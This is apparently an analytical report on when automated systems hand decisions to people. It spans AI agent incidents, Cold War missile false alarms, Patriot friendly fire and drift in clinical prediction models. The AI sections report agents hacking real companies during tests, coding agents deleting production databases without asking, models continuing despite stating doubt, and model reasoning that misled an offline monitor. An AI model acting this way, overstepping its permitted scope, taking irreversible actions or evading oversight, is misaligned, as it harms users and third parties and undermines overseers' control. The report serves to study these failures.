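The behaviour also appeared in new simulated tests. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The absolute rates are hard to interpret because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and a model that called these environments simulated was correct.

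Training may have contributed. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first practised on impossible tasks and was rewarded for accepting failure. The second skipped that practice, and its training penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic chose the second because employees found it much more usable, but now considers leaving out the practice tasks a mistake. In a later experiment that supports this view, a version trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5. Anthropic does not report the separate effect of penalising questions. Like Uber's one-second delay, the penalty was meant to prevent needless interruptions, and it risked suppressing useful ones too.

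### Similar incidents at Meta and Google

On 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during testing (Reuters, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). The hack was attributed to a misconfiguration by Irregular in a company statement quoted by Willison (2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In September, Google confirmed that Gemini models had entered three companies' servers in May during another misconfigured Irregular test. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the models retrieved no information.

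These cases show that the problem also occurs in systems other than Claude. They are weaker evidence of how often it occurs, because they all involved the same testing company. In an OpenAI incident in July, the agent found and exploited an unknown vulnerability to reach the internet, whereas the agents in the other cases had an open connection.

### Coding agents that deleted live data

Agents have also caused damage in ordinary work. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by the engineer Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata), describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wiped out an online course platform on 26 February 2026. Grigorev was using Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud systems based on a "state file" that records what exists. He had left the file on his old computer, so Terraform treated the live systems as nonexistent and began to create duplicates.

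Grigorev noticed the long list of new systems, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over his old Terraform files for comparison. The agent unpacked them and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the live platform. It then said it would run Terraform's "destroy" command because Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly.

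The agent's stated reason depended on the state file covering only the duplicates. The agent announced the command but didn't ask for confirmation or express any doubt. Grigorev thought the reason sounded logical and let the agent proceed. The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of coursework, and its automatic backups. Amazon's cloud division restored the data about 24 hours later.

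Grigorev blames himself for relying too heavily on the agent. It had earlier advised him to keep his two projects separate, and he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The announcement gave him a chance to intervene, but it didn't mention that the state file had changed, which he needed to know.

The second case involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Crane, reports that an agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds in April 2026, without announcing anything. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, was working in a staging environment, a separate area for testing changes. It met a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, though nobody had told it to delete anything.

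When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and should have asked first. This is weak evidence of what happened inside the model before the deletion, because the agent wrote it afterwards in response to an accusing question. Such questions can change a model's answer. In Anthropic's experiments, Opus 4.7 initially said in 75% of answers that it had permission to attack the real company. When then asked who had granted permission, it conceded every time that it had none.

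The hosting company, Railway, recovered the data. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes for Railway that its website already delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but the agent used the programming interface, which carried them out immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the interface. An undo period reduces the loss from an error (L in the rule for calling a human), so it protects users even from an agent that is always confident.

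### How often agents stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides data on ordinary use from a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more often as tasks became harder, but the agent's stops increased faster. According to a summary of the study reposted by the investment association CFA UK, the agent asked for clarification on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as users interrupted it.

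Experienced users checked fewer actions before they ran but interrupted the agent more often. Full automatic approval rose from roughly 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% among people with 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. This style of supervision suits mistakes that unfold slowly, but it leaves too little time to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

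Anthropic suggests that the pattern of questions shows some calibration, but warns that the agent may not stop at the right moments. Complex tasks involve more decisions, so the agent could ask more questions even if it couldn't tell which decisions were risky. A better test would compare how often it asked before actions that turned out badly with how often it asked before those that turned out well. Complexity also differs from novelty, since a simple request can hide an unfamiliar danger, as Grigorev's clean-up did.

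The most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Only 11% of stops were to get approval before taking an action, a kind of stop that might have saved either database.

These figures cover questions the agent chose to ask. Claude Code also requests permission before it runs commands or changes files, unless the user turns this off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people grow tired of these prompts and stop reading them carefully. A prompt that appears before every command doesn't show whether the agent is unsure.

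### Low confidence or a disposition to continue

An agent may fail to stop because it underestimates the danger or because its estimate has too little effect on what it does. Better calibration, which researchers usually test on questions with known answers, would help only with the first problem.

Mythos 5 showed clear signs of the second. Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real and reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. This large change in stated doubt had no clear effect on behaviour, whereas in the question-answering experiments described earlier, changing a model's internal confidence changed how often it abstained.

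The models' own probabilities were often high enough to justify stopping. When asked at action 81 for the chance that its target was real, Mythos 5 answered 5%. At a 5% chance of harm, a call is justified if the harm would be more than 20 times as bad as making the call, and publishing malicious software to strangers surely would be. When the questioner asked why it was proceeding, the model lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less and argued that registering an account was not yet harmful. When asked what its target was, Opus 4.7 gave an average probability of 25% that it was a real company unconnected with the exercise. That would justify a call if the harm would be more than four times as bad as making the call.

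When Anthropic inserted a line stating unambiguously that the connection led to the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, although it searched for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs. A clear notice forbidding access stopped Opus 4.7 completely. The models therefore stopped only when they were nearly certain of harm. Ford's braking software was similarly biased towards carrying on, since it needed the highest confidence score before making an emergency stop.

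Mythos 5 was also harder to stop once it had momentum. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped it in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Together with the decline in stated doubt, this suggests that commitment to a task can distort an agent's confidence, so the two explanations overlap.

Giving an agent a way to stop can greatly change its behavior. When Anthropic let the research model end the task without penalty if the test environment had failed, the model quit in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. No equivalent experiments exist for the two database deletions, so nobody knows whether those agents had doubts and acted anyway.

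### Developers as their own investigators

Unlike a crash investigator, a developer can rerun the system from the moment before its mistake and change one piece of evidence at a time. Such reruns overturned one of Anthropic's early conclusions. In July, the company cited the research model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism, but in replays of that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

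Anthropic still chooses the questions and the methods. Its assessment relied heavily on other language models to classify answers, and its tools for reading a model's internal state can produce false explanations. Using these tools, Anthropic found hints of unstated doubt in 19% of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, which it treats as only weak evidence. A model's written reasoning can also mislead automated checks. Anthropic's offline monitor, which reviews transcripts but does not block actions as they happen, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. That rose to about 50% when researchers removed the model's reasoning from the transcripts. Anthropic's newer live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour in the company's tests.

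Outside scrutiny has been limited. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation organisation, broad access to investigate the incidents. METR does not appear to have published its findings as of early December 2026. In October it released a separate report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in it that they worked only from the company's own document and that Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions.

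Other companies have disclosed much less. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) calls Meta's statement brief and vague, and *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Google kept its incidents quiet for months. Victims may not supply the missing information. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic itself missed the fourth incident when it first searched about 141,000 test runs.

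## Historical records: missile warning and air defence

Governments have usually disclosed failures of automated systems more slowly and less completely than AI companies have. Outsiders know about two false missile alarms, one at an American radar station in 1960 and one in a Soviet satellite system in 1983, mostly from declassified histories, later reconstructions and one officer's memories. The records are better for 2003, when US Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft, but the full version of the main American report is classified. None of the three cases has a public log comparable to the one from Tempe, so it is harder to establish what each system computed and how close it came to causing a catastrophe.

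### Thule, 1960: echoes from the moon

On 5 October 1960, a new radar station at Thule, Greenland, picked up echoes from the rising moon. The echoes set off a missile alarm at the Colorado headquarters of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command. Ray reports in *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force study, that the alarm was level five, the highest at the time.

Thule was the first of three stations in the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS). Its search radars swept two fan-shaped beams across the sky, one at 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees. Computers would calculate a missile's path from its positions and predict its point of impact to within 300 miles. The system was designed to give at least 15 minutes of warning.

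A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. An echo from the limit of the search radars' range, about 2,500 nautical miles, takes roughly 0.03 seconds, while one from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds. By then a radar has normally sent out many more pulses, and it can register the late echo as a reply to a recent pulse from something much closer. This is the likely mechanism, though Ray does not describe it.

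In 1957 the Air Force required the designers to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but apparently nobody considered the moon. NORAD's historical summary for early 1961 dates the station's initial operation to 30 September 1960, five days before the alarm, and fully automatic operation to the following January. Early plans had included tracking radars at Thule, partly to reduce false alarms, but a funding limit delayed them, and builders did not finish the first until July 1961.

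The computers predicted no impacts, which Ray gives as the reason NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. The alarm level evidently did not depend on a predicted impact, so people had to notice the mismatch themselves. The moon's speed was another clue, since it took 20 minutes to climb from the lower beam to the upper one, far too slow for a missile. But a real attack might have landed by then.

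Retellings often add that the computers reported an attack with 99.9% certainty. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives this figure without a source. Ray gives no percentage, and the figure's origin is unclear. The evidence shows that the system raised its highest alarm, but not that it calculated a probability.

Accounts also disagree about the number of missiles and how calm the staff were. *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U. S. Bombers to Runways*, a press article from just over a year later, mentions a false signal of one missile. Time, reporting on a television re-creation, describes more than a hundred objects on the screens and staff considering advising Washington to retaliate. Wright notes that some versions describe a calm check and others near panic. Ray and Time both report that the computers predicted no impact points, which makes that detail more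 credible than the rest.

Engineers soon stopped moon echoes from reaching the computer. Vehicles and test equipment near the antennas then caused more false alarms. Satellites and their debris later caused others, until a modification in July 1961 dealt with those too. Each fix addressed only errors that had already occurred, so NORAD still needed people to catch new ones.

### Oko, 1983: sunlight on clouds

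Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker near Moscow that received the reports.

The satellites used infrared sensors to look for the hot gases of a rising missile. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explain that the Soviet Union had them view American missile fields at a grazing angle, through a lot of air, so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. That night, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was in line with the sun and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. High clouds, above most of the absorbing air, probably reflected sunlight straight into the sensors.

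This alignment can occur near the autumn equinox. The Soviet Union had added the satellites to its command system only that year, so operators had probably never seen the alignment in regular service. Forden and colleagues call the cloud explanation a guess, but it fits with the Soviet Union apparently starting to use another satellite in 1984 to watch the same fields from a different angle. According to Russia Matters, programmers also rewrote the software to filter out such reflections.

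Forden and colleagues attribute the additional reported launches to different clouds reflecting the same sunlight. The five reports therefore had a common cause and were not independent evidence of an attack, though the rising count could easily have looked like mounting evidence. Forden and colleagues give no reliability rating for the alarm. Because there is no public log, any claim that the system rated its warning as highly reliable relies on people's memories.

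Petrov later gave two main reasons for disbelieving the alarm. He expected a real American attack to be massive, and ground radars showed no missiles. The absence of radar detections would have carried little weight at first. The satellites could give about 30 minutes of warning and the radars about 15, so even in a real attack the radars would have shown nothing for the first 15 minutes or so. Petrov's early judgement must have depended mostly on his expectation about how an attack would begin.

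Expecting a real attack to be large would not have helped anyone recognize an American false alarm four years earlier. On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack somehow fed into NORAD's live displays. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, later the US defense secretary, on what followed. An aide telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to wake the president, the aide called to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The simulated attack was as large as anyone would expect a real one to be, and only independent sensors revealed that it was false.

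### How near the 1983 alarm came to a launch

Popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Forden and colleagues, who admire him, call the incident "all but disastrous". The timing was bad because Soviet leaders feared that a NATO exercise planned for that autumn was cover for an invasion.

But Petrov did not control any missiles. His centre's job was to validate satellite warnings before passing them to the main early-warning command centre, and Soviet leaders would still have had to decide what to do. Forden and colleagues say it is unclear how a launch was authorised at the time. They also think the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, since Petrov recalled calls that seem to have come from there asking for more information. If so, senior officers already knew of the alarm and did not act on it. Podvig has since said it is unlikely that Petrov single-handedly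 prevented a strike.

The sceptical view is more convincing as an account of the whole chain of command, but Petrov's decision still mattered. If he had confirmed the false alarm, his superiors would have had less time and a stronger reason to believe the attack was real. Without Soviet records of what his superiors knew and did that night, it is impossible to say how much this would have raised the chance of a launch.

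Petrov's testimony needs some caution too. The incident stayed secret until the early 1990s, so his public account came years later. He had also been under investigation and believed officials wanted to make him a scapegoat for faulty equipment, which gave him a reason to defend his conduct.

### Patriot, 2003: friendly aircraft classified as missiles

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. In a separate incident, a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

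The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry into the first case. Patriot's software classified objects by their flight path and other features, including whether they answered an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query. As the Tornado began its descent, it matched the profile of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The software's criteria for these missiles were very broad because they covered many models from around the world. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

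The Tornado did not answer the IFF query, probably because its equipment had lost power. Some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit, so the crew did not know that the aircraft was no longer identifying itself as friendly. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Some of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its soldiers had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

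The crew saw a symbol indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired. The inquiry's summary contains no mention of a confidence score or of any sign that the classification was doubtful.

Patriot was built for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq it operated among many friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, compared with some 41,000 coalition flights. Friendly fire destroyed two aircraft, or about one per 20,000 flights. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts friendly fire at 18% of Patriot's engagements, which matches two aircraft out of eleven targets. When real threats are this rare, even very few misclassifications can make up a large share of a crew's engagements.

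The share of mistaken engagements may have been even higher for the type of alarm that led a crew to shoot down the Tornado. If those eleven engagements were the only ones, the Tornado was the only target any crew engaged as an anti-radiation missile, so the one engagement of that type was a mistake.

### Why the Patriot crew did not catch the error

A person made the final decision to fire on the Tornado. According to CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, Patriot has an automatic and a semi-automatic mode, and the British summary states that the crew launched the missile. But the Defense Science Board described the operating protocol as largely automatic and found that operators were trained to trust the software. The inquiry also found that crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

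A long focus on ballistic missiles had made this worse. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which said that 12 years of this focus had let officers' skills in tracking other air traffic decline. FlightGlobal, citing a separate US report, adds that this battery's operators were newly trained. They had still followed the rules of engagement, which the inquiry criticised for not protecting friendly aircraft.

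The Tornado would probably have been saved if the crew had waited, because the software was likely to reclassify it correctly as its flight path changed. In Tempe, by contrast, reclassifying made the software lose track of danger.

Waiting also risks letting a real missile through. Suppose crews had waited in all eleven engagements and this had saved both aircraft. If letting a missile through were as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, waiting would have been worthwhile as long as it let through fewer than two of the nine missiles. Commanders feared chemical warheads, which would strengthen the case for firing early. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, and expected this to require changes to software, displays and training.

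### Mandatory review in place of self-triggered escalation

In 1960 and 1983, people examined the alarms because procedure always required it, not because the machines had indicated any uncertainty. At Thule the system raised its highest alarm, so a rule that called for human review only when the system's confidence was low would probably not have applied. Mandatory review avoids this weakness because it does not depend on the system's confidence.

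Having a person review each alarm is practical for missile warning because alarms are rare and a mistaken launch would be catastrophic. A car makes far too many decisions for a person to review each one. Reviewing alarms also cannot help when a system misses a danger, as Tesla's software did at Williston, because there is no alarm to review.

The Patriot case shows how little a required human decision can achieve when the person sees only what the software has concluded. NORAD's staff could check for impact predictions, and in 1979 they could consult other sensors. The Patriot crew's main independent check was the IFF query, and when the Tornado's faulty equipment didn't reply, this seemed to confirm the software's conclusion. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out a related difficulty, which is that people normally do not know how an AI system reaches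 its conclusions, so they cannot be certain its assessment is correct.

The reviewers in 1960 and 1983 could also prevent disaster by doing nothing. This made their task easier than that of the Air France 447 pilots, who had to find and carry out the right action. The Patriot crew could also have prevented disaster by doing nothing, but its training favoured firing.

Even in missile warning, forces sometimes acted before people had finished checking the alarm. During the 1979 alarm, ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip made NORAD's computer send false messages that 2 and then 200 missiles had been launched from submarines, and bomber crews started their engines. Journalists asked at the time whether Soviet officers might see such preparations and respond with their own, and an American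 defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that further false alerts were possible and the country must keep relying on the "human element" of the warning system. The political scientist Scott Sagan is less confident in human review. According to the National Security Archive, he argues that the same alarms might have led to worse decisions if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. The historical record cannot settle this disagreement, because people caught every false alarm in it before anyone launched a nuclear weapon. Several successes show that human review can work, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how often it would fail.

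## Studies of clinical models after population, coding and equipment changes

Unlike missile-warning systems, hospital models produce thousands of scores that researchers can later compare with what happened to the patients. Several teams have made this comparison before and after a change in the patients, the records or the equipment.

### How a change in record-keeping reaches a risk score

A hospital risk model estimates the probability of some event from items in a patient's electronic record, such as vital signs, laboratory results and diagnoses. A common type, logistic regression, multiplies each item by a fixed weight and adds the products to get a total, z. It then converts z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The hospital's software alerts staff when the probability passes a threshold.

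Diagnoses often enter the sum as 1 if the record contains a certain code and 0 if it does not. Suppose a patient's other items add up to −3 and a code for heart failure adds 1, so z is −2 and the predicted risk is 12%. If the hospital adopts new codes and nobody updates the model, the software finds no match and enters 0, which lowers the predicted risk to 5% even though the patient is just as ill. Nothing marks the new score as unreliable, because 0 is also the normal input for everyone without heart failure.

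In October 2015, American hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9 to ICD-10). In *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues cite an analysis of insurance claims from more than 18 million adults. In one in six diagnostic categories, the share of people with the diagnosis rose or fell by more than 20% at the switch. Translating old codes into new ones therefore does not guarantee that a category still covers the same patients.

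Finlayson and colleagues also describe a model for predicting deaths in intensive care. Its predictions suddenly got worse when the hospital replaced its data software. The new software recorded the same measurements slightly differently, and the model worked with both products only after researchers modified its inputs.

### Sepsis models before and after the new codes

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) studied how well sepsis models perform over time. They could not obtain the commercial models sold by Dascena and Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, so they built replicas from the inputs each company was known to use. Epic uses more than 40 inputs, including chronic illnesses, while Dascena uses six vital signs and the patient's age.

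The data came from about 50,000 intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 2008 and 2019. Each replica used up to 24 hours of a patient's data to predict sepsis six hours ahead. The researchers trained the replicas on patients from 2008–2010, then tested them on other patients from those years and on all patients from three later periods.

The performance measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. The table shows averages over three runs.

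| Inputs | Model | 2008–10 | 2011–13 | 2014–16 | 2017–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's list | Neural network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic's list | Logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Epic's list without ICD codes | Neural network | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic's list without ICD codes | Logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Dascena's list | Neural network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
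| Dascena's list | Logistic regression | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

The neural network with Epic's inputs ended up little better than chance. Yang and colleagues then removed the nine diagnoses that depended on ICD codes, such as diabetes and hypertension, and retrained it. The retrained network's AUC fell by 0.045 instead of 0.204, so the codes account for nearly four-fifths of the original decline.

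The logistic regression lost about 0.08 whether or not the codes were removed. The paper does not explain this. One possible reason is that logistic regression adds up each input's contribution separately, so losing the codes leaves the other contributions intact, whereas a neural network can learn combinations in which a missing diagnosis also changes the effect of other inputs.

An ordinary test would not have exposed the weakness. When the researchers randomly mixed patients from all years for training and testing, the neural network with Epic's full list scored 0.787, the best result, although the codes had added only 0.004. A developer choosing a design on that basis would have picked the one that deteriorated most over time.

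Besides the coding change, sepsis began later in the intensive-care stay by 2017–2019, at 12 hours on average compared with 9 in the first period. Staff also took far fewer laboratory samples early in the stay, and screens for MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, fell by 86%. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered both antibiotics and a microbiology sample, so a change in sampling also changed which patients met the definition and when they met it. Clinicians told the researchers that the hospital's acquisitions and partnerships might have altered its mix of patients and its practices.

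These results do not measure the performance of Epic's or Dascena's real products, which may handle codes differently. The study also did not account for hospitals' ability to retrain a model. The three-year periods are too coarse to show a drop in October 2015, though the earlier yearly comparison by Fernández-Narro and colleagues also found a break when the codes changed. AUC measures only ranking, so it cannot show whether the models' predicted risks became too high or too low.

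A simple count of diagnoses in the replicas' inputs would probably have revealed the problem. After the switch, the replicas could no longer recognise newly coded diagnoses, so diabetes and hypertension would have almost disappeared from those inputs. No single patient's record would have looked strange, because many patients have neither condition, so a runtime monitor would have had to examine many patients together.

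### Epic's model at Michigan and elsewhere

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals were using, on about 38,500 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documentation. At the hospital's chosen threshold, the model raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

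Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from different definitions. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said the model had in effect learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and did not credit the model for alerts sent after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was not the one that mattered to patients.

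The Michigan result is therefore weak evidence that the model got worse over time. It shows instead that a model can do well at the task its developers set but still be poor at catching sepsis that staff have missed, which is what its users need.

Epic replied that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It said that Michigan's threshold was relatively low, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would cause fewer false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold would also have missed at least as many cases, and changing the threshold does not change the AUC. Retuning the weights might have changed it, but *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes this version's coefficients as static. Epic also rejected the charge of secrecy, saying that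 its customers could see the full formula.

Other hospitals got very different results from the same model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Its performance would presumably also decline at a hospital that began to admit more such patients, even if the software stayed the same.

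Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and was lower at every site. The old version ran silently on the same patients, so a change in the patients cannot explain the difference.

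Even with local training, the four systems needed different alert thresholds to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 on the model's 100-point scale, while the other three needed 29, 35 and 37. A score of 20 would have triggered an alert only at Michigan. At these thresholds, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

Epic also recommends disregarding the new version's scores in the first hour if no blood count is available, because they vary widely. At Michigan, this rule left 30% of sepsis cases without a usable score before sepsis began. The rule is a crude form of abstention, triggered by a missing input rather than by the model's confidence. It keeps clinicians from relying on some unreliable scores, but they still need another way to notice patients who have no usable score.

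By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to figures from Epic that Wong and colleagues cite. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first.

### Calibration drift

A model can keep ranking patients well while its risk estimates become increasingly inaccurate. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a model trained in a hospital where 10% of patients develop sepsis and then used in one where 20% do. If patients with sepsis look the same in both hospitals, and so do patients without it, a given patient's odds of sepsis are 2.25 times as high in the second hospital. A patient with an estimated risk of 30% would have an actual risk of about 49%. The ranking of patients, and therefore the AUC, would not change.

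Davis and colleagues measured this kind of error over nine years. They trained several types of model to predict acute kidney injury, using patients admitted to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003, and tested the models on patients admitted up to 2012. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, the models' ability to rank patients by risk stayed fairly stable, with an AUC of around 0.75, but all of them increasingly overestimated the risk. The actual rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, while patients became older and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer.

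*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis's thesis, reports a similar pattern for models that predicted death within 30 days of admission. Neural networks and random forests, which combine many decision trees, drifted less than regression models did. Neither type of model is safer in general, though, since in the Boston sepsis data the neural network with Epic's inputs performed much worse than the regression. Davis measured calibration, whereas the Boston study measured ranking, and the Boston models also suddenly lost inputs.

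EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* summarises its record over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, at the start of the study, EuroSCORE predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6% and 2.8% died, so the overestimate had grown from a factor of about 1.4 to 2.7.

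EuroSCORE's formula stayed the same, so its average predicted risk could rise only because patients' recorded characteristics had changed (covariate shift). Deaths fell even so, because patients with the same recorded characteristics had become less likely to die (concept shift). A surgeon who relied on the predicted risk might have advised a patient against an operation that had become much safer.

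A model that overestimates risk in this way will also flag cases for human attention too often, and a hospital that checks only the AUC will not notice.

### New machines and old thresholds in breast screening

*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) explains how a change of equipment can have a similar effect on models that read images. A model gives each mammogram a score, and developers choose a threshold above which it flags the woman for further checks. If a new scanner raises every score by the same amount, women with cancer still rank above the others just as often, so the AUC doesn't change, but the model flags more women. If the scanner lowers every score by the same amount, the AUC still doesn't change, but the model misses more cancers.

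In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), Kelly, Wilson and colleagues from Google and several British hospitals and universities studied Google's mammography model in the National Health Service. They first tested it on 115,973 past screenings. It flagged 6.3% of women screened on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those screened on a newer one. The machines may have served different kinds of women, so the hardware may not account for the whole difference.

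The researchers then ran the model live at 12 London screening sites in 2023, without letting its results affect anyone's care. They had set its threshold using images from 2016. After about two weeks the model was flagging far more women than intended, so they raised the threshold.

| Screening service | Flagged at first threshold | First human reader, same period | Flagged at adjusted threshold | First human reader, same period |
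|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

The model's AUC was 0.98 both in the past data and in live use, so it did not reveal the problem. The change was visible in the share of women the model flagged, which can be calculated from its outputs without any diagnoses. The human readers' figures served as a rough control, since a real rise in suspicious images should have affected them too. Kelly and colleagues caution that the mix of women varied a lot from week to week, which makes smaller shifts hard to detect.

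Roschewitz and colleagues propose correcting such shifts automatically. Their method adjusts the scores from a new scanner so that their distribution matches the one developers used to set the threshold. It requires images from as few as 250 women and does not need their diagnoses. On one unfamiliar scanner, the method raised sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (a score that is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one) from 0.295 to 0.651. On two others, the score barely changed because the shift had mostly replaced one kind of error with the other, but the method largely restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity.

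The correction assumes that cancer is about as common among women scanned on the new machine as it was among those scanned on the old one. If a clinic began to screen women at higher risk, matching the old distribution would wrongly lower their scores. The researchers simulated the arrival of new scanners and a software update instead of following real changes, and several of them worked for Kheiron, which sells mammography software.

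*The impact of updated imaging software* tested machine-learning models for breast cancer on ultrasound images from before and after a software update, and found that some still performed well after the update while others did not. Hospitals therefore have to test their own model on their own equipment.

### Four hospital systems in daily use

Most of these studies tested replicas or followed models only briefly after their introduction. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems through 18 to 24 months of routine use at one large healthcare organisation. Nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds during that time.

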